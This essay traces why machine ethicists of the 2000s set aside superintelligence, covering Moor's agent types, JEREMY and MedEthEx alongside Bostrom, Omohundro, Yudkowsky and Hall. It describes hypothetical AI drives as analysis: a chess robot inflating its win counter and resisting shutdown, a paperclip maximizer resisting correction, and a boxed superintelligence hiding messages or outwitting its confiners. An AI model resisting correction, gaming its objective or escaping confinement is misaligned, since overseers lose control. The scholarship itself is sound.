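# Why machine ethics in the 2000s set aside questions about superintelligence

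## Machine ethics and the superintelligence arguments of the time

Machine ethics is the field that tries to enable machines to make ethically acceptable decisions. It took shape in the 2000s, when a small group of philosophers and computer scientists began to ask, for instance, how a robot in an old woman's home should weigh her health against her right to be left alone. By then, other writers had been arguing for decades that machines might become far more intelligent than people, and that the fate of humanity could then depend on what those machines were trying to do. The two groups occasionally attended the same conferences, but machine ethicists spent nearly all their effort on near-term systems, meaning machines that already existed or that people expected within a few years, such as medical advisers, care robots and military robots. That choice needs explaining because questions about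 the aims of a very intelligent machine seem to be questions of machine ethics.

### What the field set out to do

In their 2011 anthology *Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson contrasted their field with computer ethics, an older field that asks how people should behave when they use computers. They argued that as long as a machine is a tool, the user is responsible for using it well. But a Roomba, unlike an ordinary vacuum cleaner, moves around a room without anyone steering it, and a person who supervised its every move would lose the benefit of having it. They concluded that machines need ethics built into them once they act without supervision in matters that can hurt people.

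The Andersons' main example was a demonstration video of a robot that does little more than give reminders. It asks an elderly woman to show it her empty pillbox, then lectures her on taking her medicine while a relative watches over the internet. When she has guests and sends it away, it replies, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons saw paternalism, a likely breach of privacy and a false promise of affection even in this simple machine, and concluded that concern about the ethics of such systems was overdue.

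The field took much of its vocabulary from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines by their relation to ethics. An *ethical impact agent* merely has good or bad effects. Moor's example was the robot camel jockey in Qatar, which replaced enslaved boys. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers made it do so, like a cash machine that does not cheat customers or an autopilot that keeps passengers safe. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles and reasons from them. A *full ethical agent* has consciousness, intentions and free will, as people ordinarily assume adult humans do. Moor noted in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (Philosophy Now) that one machine can belong to several types. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the scheme's value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

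Moor explained explicit ethical agents by comparing them to chess programs. A chess program represents the board, lists the legal moves and rates each by how much it helps to achieve checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would represent a situation, list the possible actions and rate each by an ethical theory. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism suits this well because it already works by arithmetic. For each person an action affects, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (say, from −2 to 2) by its duration in days and its probability. An intense pleasure that lasts three days and has a 50% chance of occurring therefore counts as 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The machine adds up these numbers for everyone affected, does the same for each possible action, and chooses the one with the highest total.

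Susan Leigh Anderson found that theory too simple. She preferred W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, each of which holds unless another duty outweighs it in a given case, and she thought a machine could learn which duty should take priority by generalizing from cases with a clear answer. She considered the explicit agent the ultimate goal of the field, because people would accept a machine as ethical only if it could justify its conduct by a principle they found reasonable. Some contributors to the anthology, including Bruce McLaren, disagreed and were uneasy about letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

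Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen drew a similar distinction from an engineering perspective. Under *operational morality*, designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and build in the right response. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* treats this as an outgrowth of engineers' long-standing concern with safe and reliable tools. *Functional morality* begins when designers can no longer foresee those situations and the machine needs some limited ability to weigh moral considerations itself. *Moral Machines*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which Wallach and Allen set out their view, points out that this modest standard has the advantage of not requiring full conscious agency. It therefore leaves room for an *artificial moral agent*, Wallach and Allen's term for a machine that makes moral decisions whether or not it is conscious.

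In 2000 Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent", which introduced the "moral Turing test". A machine would pass this test by giving good answers to ethical dilemmas. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen recalled that he had worked mostly on animal cognition, had taken graduate courses in artificial intelligence, and brought in Varner for the ethics. He started with the technical question of whether a computer could compute what Kant's or Bentham's theory prescribes.

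From 2002, Iva Smit chaired a workshop on ethical decision making in humans and machines in Baden-Baden, Germany, where Allen, Wallach, the Andersons and others met. The Andersons organized a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, in 2005. The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* devoted an issue to the subject in the summer of 2006. In that issue, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics* that the field was important. Wallach and Allen (2009) wrote the first book to map the field, *Moral machines*. They called the software of the day "ethically blind" and listed several rival names for the new inquiry, from machine morality to roboethics. The Andersons published their anthology in 2011.

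### The arguments already in print

A superintelligence is a machine much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it could only play chess.

The British statistician Good (1965) made the oldest of the well-known arguments in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

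In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He argued that neither locking such a machine up nor building rules into it would keep people safe. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, saw as much danger in replication as in intelligence. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can all copy themselves, which puts mass destruction within reach of small groups.

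After Joy, the discussion turned toward design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), who worked at a small nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, gave the name Friendly AI to the project of building a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people. He ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that the choice of a superintelligence's top goal is of the utmost importance, since the machine could probably defeat any attempt to stop it. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts the earth, then parts of space, into paperclip factories. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) generalized the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, published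 in conference proceedings early in 2008. He wrote that a harmless goal is not enough to make a system harmless, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources unless someone deliberately counteracts these tendencies.

All of this was reasoning from premises, since nobody had a machine to experiment on. Vinge and Bostrom also hedged more than their reputations suggest. Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. For example, single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, and the hardware of 1992 could then have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Bostrom asked only that people not dismiss as negligible the probability of superintelligence within the lifetime of some people then alive. A reader could therefore reject Vinge's dates and still think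 the ethical questions deserved some work.

### What an ethicist could have worked on

Published answers to the question of what goals people should give a machine that will surpass them were thin. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) traced the question to a 1959 lecture in which Good said that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1982 Good doubted that anyone could specify such an aim, since philosophers had tried for 2,500 years without success. He thought that perhaps people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve the philosophical problems. Bostrom favored a philanthropic top goal, with a significant share of the benefits going to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures. He too was willing to let the machine work out much of the detail.

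The machine ethicists had the right training for this problem, but they were working on a much easier version of it. Susan Leigh Anderson could accept an incomplete ethical theory because her machines would work in limited domains and people could refuse them autonomy wherever the right answer was in dispute. Neither limit applies to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also thought that particular moral verdicts were the less important part of the work. He separated the *content* of a machine's morality (whether it decides a given case correctly) from *acquisition* (whether it can learn to) and *structure* (whether it wants to learn), and considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI. By that division, programming Bentham's sum is work on content and learning to rank Ross's duties is work on acquisition, so neither addresses structure.

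Bostrom thought that a machine with good goals would keep them even as it rewrote itself. If its top goal is X, it judges every option, including changing that goal to Y, by how far the option serves X. A machine that pursues Y will usually bring about less X, so the machine has no reason to make the change. He restricted the argument to systems with a definite, explicit top goal, which humans may not have. Omohundro reached the same conclusion but allowed for a few odd exceptions, such as a machine that adopts a desire to retaliate in order to deter its enemies. Yudkowsky worried more about accidents during self-modification, and wanted friendliness to survive programming errors and drastic changes in the machine's intelligence and design. The argument for stability applies equally to bad goals, so Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist any attempt to correct it.

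So it matters a great deal what a powerful system does with a slightly wrong objective. *Optimization pressure* is the force with which a system searches for whatever scores best on its objective, including outcomes nobody intended. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If its designers tell it to maximize the number in an internal register that counts its wins, a capable enough robot will skip the chess and raise the number. If they instead define the goal as games actually won, the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while off, and a reason to acquire computing power and energy, because these help it win more. Nobody has to program in self-defense or greed. A weak chess program with the same objective does none of this because it cannot find or carry out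 such plans.

Omohundro chose chess as his example in reply to Ron Arkin, a roboticist who worked on the ethics of military robots. Arkin had closed his talk at the same event by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines, using chess as an example of a harmless application. Omohundro answered that the application hardly matters once the system is powerful enough.

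This reflects a disagreement about where to begin. Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a bridge, since a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks, but a tank may not be able to cross one designed for minivans. An AI that stays friendly with enormous power would probably be safe running a city's traffic lights, whereas success with traffic lights shows little about the powerful case. He also argued from the number of lives at stake, which is a few million for automated traffic control and billions for superintelligence. Multiplying lives by probability, a 0.1 percent chance of superintelligence deserves as much attention as a certainty of automated traffic control. Yudkowsky did not accept the multiplication as a strict rule, and his argument assumes that useful work can be done before any such machine exists. Someone who doubts that can accept his view of the stakes and still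 choose to work first on a simple system such as the pillbox.

### Three ways to leave a question alone

Researchers may neglect a question because they do not know of it. They may also *set it aside*, mentioning it but declining to work on it, or *reject* it by arguing that one of its premises is false. These three cases need different explanations. A shortage of grant money or a fear of ridicule can explain why a researcher sets a question aside, but neither is a reason to think the question mistaken.

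Ignorance is a poor explanation for why the people at the center of machine ethics set aside questions about superintelligence. Bostrom's 2003 paper, which included the paperclip example, appeared in the proceedings of the Baden-Baden workshop. Smit, who edited those proceedings, co-wrote *Why Machine Ethics* with two others in 2006. Many of the engineers who later contributed to the field, however, had probably not heard of Yudkowsky.

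Examples of machine ethicists setting aside questions about superintelligence are easy to find. In *The Conscience Of The Machine*, his introduction to an issue of Philosophy Now on machine ethics, Wallach called the thought experiments of futurology fascinating and illuminating. He did not claim there that the futurologists were wrong, but he found their thought experiments highly speculative given the primitive state of AI. For the foreseeable future, he wrote, machine morality would mainly be about making autonomous systems safe and keeping their actions in line with human values.

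Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, came closer to rejecting the superintelligence arguments. "I am skeptical about the Singularity," he wrote, and he objected that many of its believers take for granted that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation, a premise on which much of the case for machine superintelligence depends. He also criticized the optimists among them for believing that such machines would be essentially friendly. Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed with him on this point, since both held that machines would not be friendly unless someone designed them to be. Because a single author can reject one part of an argument, accept another and set aside the rest, the labels are better applied to individual passages than to authors.

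Three kinds of evidence bear on why researchers set superintelligence aside: published documents, grant records and later testimony. Published documents give only the reasons that authors were willing to state to editors and colleagues, and an author who feared looking foolish is unlikely to have said so in print. Silence is even harder to interpret, because an author who didn't mention superintelligence could equally have been unaware of the arguments or have avoided them deliberately. Grant records show what funders paid for, but seldom the proposals they rejected, and never the ones researchers didn't bother to write. Later testimony can fill some of these gaps, but hindsight may distort it. Superintelligence has since become a respectable subject, and people may now remember having taken it more seriously, or having had better reasons for leaving it alone, than they did at the time. Even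 Allen's account of how he came to write about artificial moral agents dates from ten years after the article appeared.

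## What the field's own texts said about superintelligence

*Moral Machines* is the best source for machine ethicists' published views on superintelligence, because Wallach and Allen set out to map the whole field. They reached the subject in the last chapter. In December 2008, as the book was coming out, Wallach read passages from that chapter to the Terasem Movement, a Florida group that held a yearly colloquium on the law of "futuristic persons", and explained how the chapter fitted into the rest of the book. Terasem's journal printed the talk two years later (Wallach 2010).

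### The last chapter of *Moral Machines*

Wallach and Allen spent the first third of the book on whether the world needs machines that make moral decisions, and whether a machine is the kind of thing that can make them. Most of the rest is about how to turn ethics into something a computer can work out, using the technology of the day or the very near future. A *top-down* designer starts from a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, and programs it in. A *bottom-up* designer lets the machine learn good behavior as a child does, or tries to make a moral sense evolve. Wallach and Allen then considered hybrids of the two, and what it might take for a machine to decide moral questions as well as a person. They left "Dangers, Rights, and Responsibilities" for the closing chapter.

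Wallach and Allen opened with invented headlines in which robots march on Washington to demand civil rights, the United Nations debates a ban on self-replicating AI, and a trading program makes itself a fortune on the currency markets. They asked whether such headlines would appear in this century or only in science fiction, and noted that serious computer scientists, legal theorists and policy experts had begun to discuss the problems behind them. They named the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec as scientists who talked enthusiastically about machines more intelligent than people. Forecasts of this kind put computers of roughly human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. Wallach and Allen pointed out that these forecasts rest on the theory that the mind works by computation and on the expectation that Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every 18 months,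 will hold for decades more. They wrote that the articles about building moral decision-making into machines were "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the "flood of writing" about speculative futures.

One of the chapter's three parts deals with the singularity and with how to make sure that machines at least as intelligent as people are friendly to them. Bostrom thought this question was of the utmost importance, but the book gives it only that part of one chapter. The other two parts deal with the legal responsibility and rights of robots and with public policy.

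The comparison suggests why Wallach and Allen wrote so little about superintelligence, though they did not say outright that the amount of speculation was the reason. If two questions matter about equally, and one has hundreds of authors while the other has a few dozen, a newcomer will probably do more good by joining the few dozen. This reasoning requires no opinion about whether superintelligence is possible or when it might arrive.

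This argument is weaker than it looks, though, because much of the speculative literature consisted of forecasts, descriptions of people achieving eternal life by uploading their minds into computers, and legal debate about whether a conscious machine could be a person. Very few authors were writing about what goals to give a superintelligence. If Wallach and Allen had counted only the literature on that question, they would have found little there too, and by the same reasoning at least a few ethicists should have worked on it. Writers who took superintelligence seriously also complained that hardly anyone worked on the ethics of machines. Good noted in 1982, as quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, that not very much had been written about ethical machines, because "the urgent drives out the important". Wallach and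 Allen saw the same shortage a quarter of a century later, but they thought the topic was competing with speculation about the future rather than with urgent matters.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Wallach and Allen gave a plainer reason for leaving a topic alone. They called the questions of whether a robot could itself be liable for damage and whether it deserved rights "futuristic compared to the aims of this book". But because others had begun to discuss these questions, they did not want to ignore them entirely, and they spent a few pages on robot pain, review boards for experiments on robots, and marriage between robots and people. This is a mild form of setting aside, since they left the far future largely to others and kept most of the book for machines that engineers might soon build.

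The philosopher who reviewed Wallach and Allen's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews did not object to its setting superintelligence aside. He contrasted the book with Joy's prediction of disaster and Moravec's dream of machines that transcend humanity. He thought that Wallach and Allen lumped physical robots together with software, made too much of autonomy, and relied too heavily on human ethics as a model. He advised aiming lower than they had, suggesting that for the foreseeable future designers would learn more from people's experience with lesser moral agents such as dogs.

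The complaint about superintelligence came from outside academic philosophy. In *Book review*, a December 2009 post on the website Bayesian Investor, the reviewer called Wallach and Allen complacent about the risks of superhuman AI. They had mentioned an argument that any AI would value human beings because diverse human ideas would help it search for new ones. The reviewer asked what would stop such an AI from tampering with human minds to make them more diverse. He also found it odd that they wondered whether Friendly AI advocates were trying to calm people's fears, since in his experience those advocates were trying to alarm AI researchers. If he reported the book correctly, Wallach and Allen knew about Friendly AI but had only a vague understanding of what its advocates wanted.

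### Allen and Wallach's reply of 2012

Allen and Wallach restated their book's case and responded to its critics in a 2012 chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics*. One of the objections they answered was that they had not given researchers on Friendly AI enough credit.

Allen and Wallach began by placing their own project between two sets of expectations. Computer scientists, busy with basic unsolved problems, were conservative about what AI would achieve, while other people believed that someone would build human-like and superhuman systems in the near future. Allen and Wallach wrote that opinions about the next twenty to fifty years varied widely, and that two groups concerned with the safety of robots had formed around these different expectations. The groups were the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians", above all the Singularity Institute, who worried about dangers to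 humanity's existence.

This is a fair description of many people on both sides, but it treats the whole disagreement as one about forecasts. It leaves out Yudkowsky's argument that, because so many lives are at stake, even someone who thinks superintelligence is quite unlikely should want somebody to work on it.

Allen and Wallach then granted that the other group's work could be valuable. They mentioned the Singularity Institute's aim of developing general mathematical models, which might, for instance, yield probabilistic predictions about AI development, and Yudkowsky's project of designing goal systems that stay stable in advanced machines. If either project succeeded, they wrote, its value for artificial moral agents would be apparent. But they asked whether it would succeed, and what other technological thresholds engineers would have to cross before putting such a goal system into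 a machine.

Allen and Wallach supported this with a comparison to machine learning. Nobody doubted that a machine able to learn would acquire many skills more easily, including moral decision-making, but until researchers developed sophisticated learning methods, any discussion of how to apply them was speculative. They implied that the same was true of stable goals. They ended by noting that more projects had appeared since 2009 that could lead the two communities to collaborate, and they encouraged this.

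So they accepted that Friendly AI was relevant and postponed it. There is a good case for doing so, since nobody in 2012 knew what a very advanced AI would look like inside. If it resembled a brain more than a calculator of expected outcomes, theorems about stable goal systems might not apply to it, and researchers would have learned more by building something modest and studying it. Other outsiders had a similar impression of the work. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, described the Friendly AI theorists' writings as "still far removed" from the practical task of programming a working moral machine. But lessons from a modest machine may not carry over to a far more capable one, and if researchers wait until engineers have crossed every threshold, they may have little time left to use what they learn.

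Allen and Wallach also did not hold their own work to this standard. Their bottom-up methods required machines that learn morality as children do or evolve a moral sense. In *Moral Machines* they considered whether a moral agent would need emotions, consciousness or a theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and intend. In 2009 all of this was research rather than working technology. It was still sensible to discuss it, because thinking about an unbuilt machine is one way to find out which parts it needs, and Yudkowsky could have defended discussing stable goals for the same reason.

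In their joint chapter, Allen and Wallach only set the superintelligence arguments aside, and their reason for doing so would no longer apply once the technology arrived. Their reply is less blunt than the skepticism Allen expressed under his own name in December 2011.

### Authors who took the subject up

A few authors in or near machine ethics did write about superintelligence at length. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton did so in a 2009 conference paper, for example, and Eric Dietrich did so in the Andersons' anthology. J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Palo Alto, was the earliest and most persistent of them.

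In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) estimated that the processing power a given sum could buy had grown by half every year since 1950, or roughly a billionfold in all. From this trend he expected computers as intelligent as people, and soon afterwards computers so much more intelligent that people would be the lower-order creatures. He thought that programming the machines to treat human beings as a special case would fail, because a machine smarter than its designers would find the loopholes, reinterpret the instructions or reprogram itself. He wanted instead an ethics that the machines would have their own reasons to follow.

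Hall looked for it in a theory of how moral codes arise. In this theory, people learn a moral code much as they learn a grammar, through an inborn faculty, and a code spreads when the groups that follow it prosper. A good code makes a group's members act against their own apparent interest, which matters when each person does best by cheating but everyone is worse off if all of them cheat. Machines that live among other machines will face such situations too. Hall thought that machines left to themselves would probably evolve consciences eventually, but only after many machine societies had exhausted themselves fighting and died out. He did not want to wait. He argued that people should study their own moral sense in enough technical detail to build something like it into machines, since "building superhuman sociopaths is a blatantly stupid thing to do", and that if they could make machines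 morally better than themselves, they had a duty to do it.

By 2007, Hall was more optimistic. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* that the Lifeboat Foundation published online as a special report, he addressed the "hard takeoff", a scenario in which a psychopathic AI suddenly appears at a superhuman level and comes to dominate the world. He proposed instead that humans have become better as they have become smarter, and that machines, without humanity's animal heritage, could go further. Hall accepted the premise of superintelligence but rejected the conclusion that it would probably be hostile, provided that people built mach​ine consciences first.

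Machine ethicists gave Hall a hearing, since the Andersons reprinted his 2000 essay in their anthology, but the people who argued with him were mostly other futurists. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, complained of vague and shifting definitions in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*. He also objected that Hall never justified his underlying standard, the dynamism of the group, and overlooked how much morality owes to high-level intelligence and consciousness. Michael Anissimov, a writer on the singularity, took Hall to believe that a superintelligence would acquire good morals without any real work by anyone. Hall replied with irritation in the Foresight Institute's *superhuman psychopaths* that readers had fixed on his claim that well-made consciences would survive among self-improving machines, and had forgotten that someone has to design and build those consciences. He thought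 the Singularity Institute had misunderstood the problem and had an unworkable plan for solving it.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) also criticized Hall in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Hall had cited the lower crime rates of people with higher IQs as partial evidence that intelligent machines might be more moral than people. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that IQ is specific to human brains and societies and has little to do with machines. They used "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, whatever the goals are.

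They then tried the field's own methods on a machine with a great deal of that power. They imagined that an unstoppable genie will return in fifty years, and that you must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. It can do almost anything, and it takes its instructions literally. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it may fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience there is. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it may painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire people to want only to lie on the ground.

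Rules do no better, because a machine treats a rule outside its goals as an obstacle to remove, and a rule inside its goals, such as one against harming humans, is ambiguous about what counts as "harm" and "human". Several researchers had proposed machines that learn ethical principles from particular cases, but such a machine may learn the wrong principles. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrated this with a story, told by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, about an army neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Muehlhauser and Helm had no space to discuss Ross's theory of duties and invited readers to test it against the genie themselves.

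None of this is an objection to a pillbox robot. If a weak machine works from a crude theory, it does a little harm and somebody corrects it. Muehlhauser and Helm showed that methods good enough for such a machine may be disastrous in a powerful one, although their examples depend largely on a genie taking its instructions literally. If it interpreted them as a sensible person would, it would not kill everyone to reduce suffering. They proposed giving the machine the values that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. They admitted that they did not know whose values to start from or whether anyone could compute the result.

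Muehlhauser and Helm worked for the Singularity Institute, and their chapter came out in a volume on the singularity that James Moor co-edited. They quoted Moor's advice that "more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics". They seem to have approached the editors first, since Muehlhauser, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, thanked an acquaintance for suggesting that he send them an abstract.

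Steve Torrance, a philosopher who wrote about machine ethics and machine consciousness, came closer to being an exception within the field. In 2012 he wrote that the singularity literature "perhaps does a service" by drawing attention to how intelligent and independent machines could become, especially once they help to design their successors. He concluded that work in machine ethics to ensure friendly AI was all the more urgent, and so treated Yudkowsky's project as part of machine ethics. Another paper of his that year, *Super-Intelligence and (Super-)Consciousness*, was about whether a superintelligence would get consciousness "for free". That question mainly concerns the nature of such a machine, though he also considered the ethical and social consequences.

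The harshest judgment of the field came from *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Topoi* by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute. They wrote that a decade of rapid growth had brought no real progress. In their view, most papers only argued about which traditional school of ethics to put into a machine, and the field discussed machines of roughly human intelligence or below. They also argued that passing the moral Turing test would show that a machine can predict people's answers to moral questions, not that it wants to act on them. They wanted machines that are safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than Moor's full ethical agents, which deliberate and reach uncertain conclusions. They named the new discipline AI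 safety engineering.

Their examples show how different this work would be. In one, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test. She asks a superintelligence, sealed off from the outside world, which to try first. A wrong answer would do no harm beyond a three-year delay, because a human devised both cures and the reply is so short that the machine can hardly hide a message in it. Yampolskiy and Fox regarded such confinement as a temporary measure, since a superintelligence might outwit the people confining it.

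Yampolskiy and Fox also addressed the hope that machines will behave well because they benefit from cooperating. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people and robots could live in peace under a shared law. They replied that a machine far more powerful than people could escape punishment and would need nothing that people had to offer. The same objection applies to Hall's theory, which explains why machines of similar strength would keep their word to one another. Under that theory, they would have much less reason to keep their word to people.

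Yampolskiy and Fox were promoting a rival approach, so their judgment of machine ethics is not neutral. But their description of what the field studied agrees with what Wallach and Allen said about their own book. The list of exceptions also supports their description, because most of the people on it came from the Singularity Institute or futurist circles.

### How far "avoided" is fair

At least one machine ethicist, Wallach, did not avoid superintelligence. A notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Wendell Wallach on the Singularity* (2007), announced him as a speaker at that year's Singularity Summit, which the Singularity Institute convened in San Francisco. The title of his talk included the phrase "technological thresholds", which he and Allen would use against Friendly AI five years later. Bailey (2007) reported on the meeting for the magazine *Reason* in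 *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* but did not mention Wallach, so it is unclear what Wallach told the audience of about 600. Bailey did report that Yudkowsky explained the intelligence explosion, Omohundro described the drives of self-improving machines, and Hall presented his plan for artificial consciences.

The Terasem talk is better evidence, because its text survives. Hall had lectured to the same colloquium in 2006, so the audience was used to hearing about machines that improve themselves. Wallach told them that "friendly AI" was one of the names for his field. He acknowledged that some people were predicting a singularity, and asked how anyone would get "from here to there". If he had privately taken superintelligence seriously and kept quiet about it only for fear of ridicule, he might have said more to a sympathetic audience. Instead, he gave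 them much the same reason for concentrating on near-term systems that he and Allen gave to academic readers. This evidence is imperfect, since his hosts had asked him to read from the book.

The Andersons, who were also at the center of the field, encountered the subject of superintelligence too. Their anthology included Hall's essay, and Hibbard raised the subject in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), a paper he submitted to their symposium.

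It is fair to say that Wallach, Allen and the Andersons avoided superintelligence in their research, since they did not work out what goal a self-improving machine should have. Muehlhauser and Helm, who were outside the field, were the ones who applied its methods to a superintelligence. But Wallach, Allen and the Andersons did not refuse to discuss the subject or pretend not to know of it. Many other contributors never mentioned superintelligence, and their texts don't show whether they were avoiding the subject or had not heard of work on it such as Yudkowsky's.

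## The assumption that engineers build each capability by hand

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, listed things that people believed a machine would never do, including telling right from wrong. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* treats these abilities as engineering problems. In its account, researchers had made progress on many of them, but moral judgment was among those that remained. The consequences were unusually serious in this case because robots were entering hospitals and armies.

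This attitude fits symbolic AI, the tradition of building machines from hand-written symbols, rules and logic. A symbolic program does what somebody has written it to do. One that diagnoses infections can't play chess unless someone writes that part too. The machine therefore gains abilities one domain at a time, as fast as programmers can write them, and ethics looks like one more component, which chooses among actions the rest of the machine can already perform.

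If engineers build each capability by hand, machine ethics has a respectable technical reason to set superintelligence aside. A machine that can't do anything very dangerous will stay that way until someone adds the ability, and whoever adds it can add the ethics for it at the same time. The papers on the field's best-known prototypes do not state this argument explicitly, but the designs follow it closely.

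### The utilitarian calculator

The Andersons began with the moral theory that looked easiest to program, Bentham's utilitarianism, which adds up the intensity × duration × probability of pleasure or displeasure for everyone affected. With the computer scientist Chris Armen, they turned a simplified version of this formula, which leaves out duration, into a program called JEREMY (Anderson, Anderson and Armen 2006, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*). The user enters each action, the name of each person it affects, and rough estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. JEREMY converts the first estimate to a five-point scale from 2 ("very pleasurable") to −2 ("very displeasurable") and the second to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total,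 or all of the top actions if there is a tie.

Suppose a woman shares a room in a nursing home, and her granddaughter could either stay there with her for three days or take her out for one. With duration back in the formula, the long visit would very likely delight the grandmother (2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8) and might mildly annoy the roommate (−1 × 3 × 0.5 = −1.5), for a total of 3.3. The outing would very likely delight the grandmother (2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6), and the roommate might enjoy the quiet (1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5), for a total of 2.1, so the program recommends the visit.

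The program maximizes a quantity, but only over two options that a person listed. It would never suggest finding the granddaughter a spare room down the hall, because nobody entered that option. Running the program on a computer a million times faster would produce the same answer sooner.

Anderson and colleagues thought an ideal version of JEREMY might follow utilitarianism better than people do, because it could do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and "consider all possible actions". The last is a far bigger change than the other two, because the program would have to find those actions, and some would score well for reasons its designers would hate. For example, a drug that kept the grandmother in a blissful stupor for ten years would score 2 × 3,650 × 0.8 = 5,840, against 3.3 for the visit. Searching for actions in this way would introduce optimization pressure, but Anderson and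 colleagues mention considering all actions only as an advantage.

The Andersons gave up on pure utilitarianism for a different reason. They objected that it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. The objection is sound, but it concerns which of two listed actions is right, and it would apply however weak the machine was.

### MedEthEx

Ross's prima facie duties avoid that result, since the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But Ross did not explain how to decide when duties conflict, beyond telling people to use their intuition. The Andersons and Armen wanted a procedure, so they borrowed the philosopher John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium*, in which one moves back and forth between particular cases and general principles, using each to correct the other. They would collect cases on which ethicists agree, have a program extract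 a principle from them, test the principle on further cases, and revise it where it failed.

They tried this in medicine, where a standard textbook theory has four duties instead of Ross's seven and where they thought ethicists agreed more than in other fields. Their program, MedEthEx, handles one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

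The three relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each of the two actions gets a whole-number score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 on autonomy if the worker believes the refusal is fully autonomous, meaning that the patient understands the situation and is free enough of outside pressure, pain, drugs and irrational fear. Otherwise it scores +1. The harm and the loss of benefit can each be absent, moderate or severe, so with the two possible autonomy scores for accepting, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

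One of them concerns a man with incurable cancer. He refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself against clear evidence that he no longer has cancer. The scores are:

| | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Accept the refusal | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference | +2 | +2 | −2 |

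The ethicists' answer is to try again. MedEthEx received this case and three others with their answers, along with four counterexamples that the researchers made by swapping the two actions in each case. It then used *inductive logic programming*, a technique that looks for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The rules state when one action is ethically preferable to another, and they work on the differences between the scores. MedEthEx found four, any one of which is enough:

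| Rule | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | at least 3 |
| B | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| C | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| D | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

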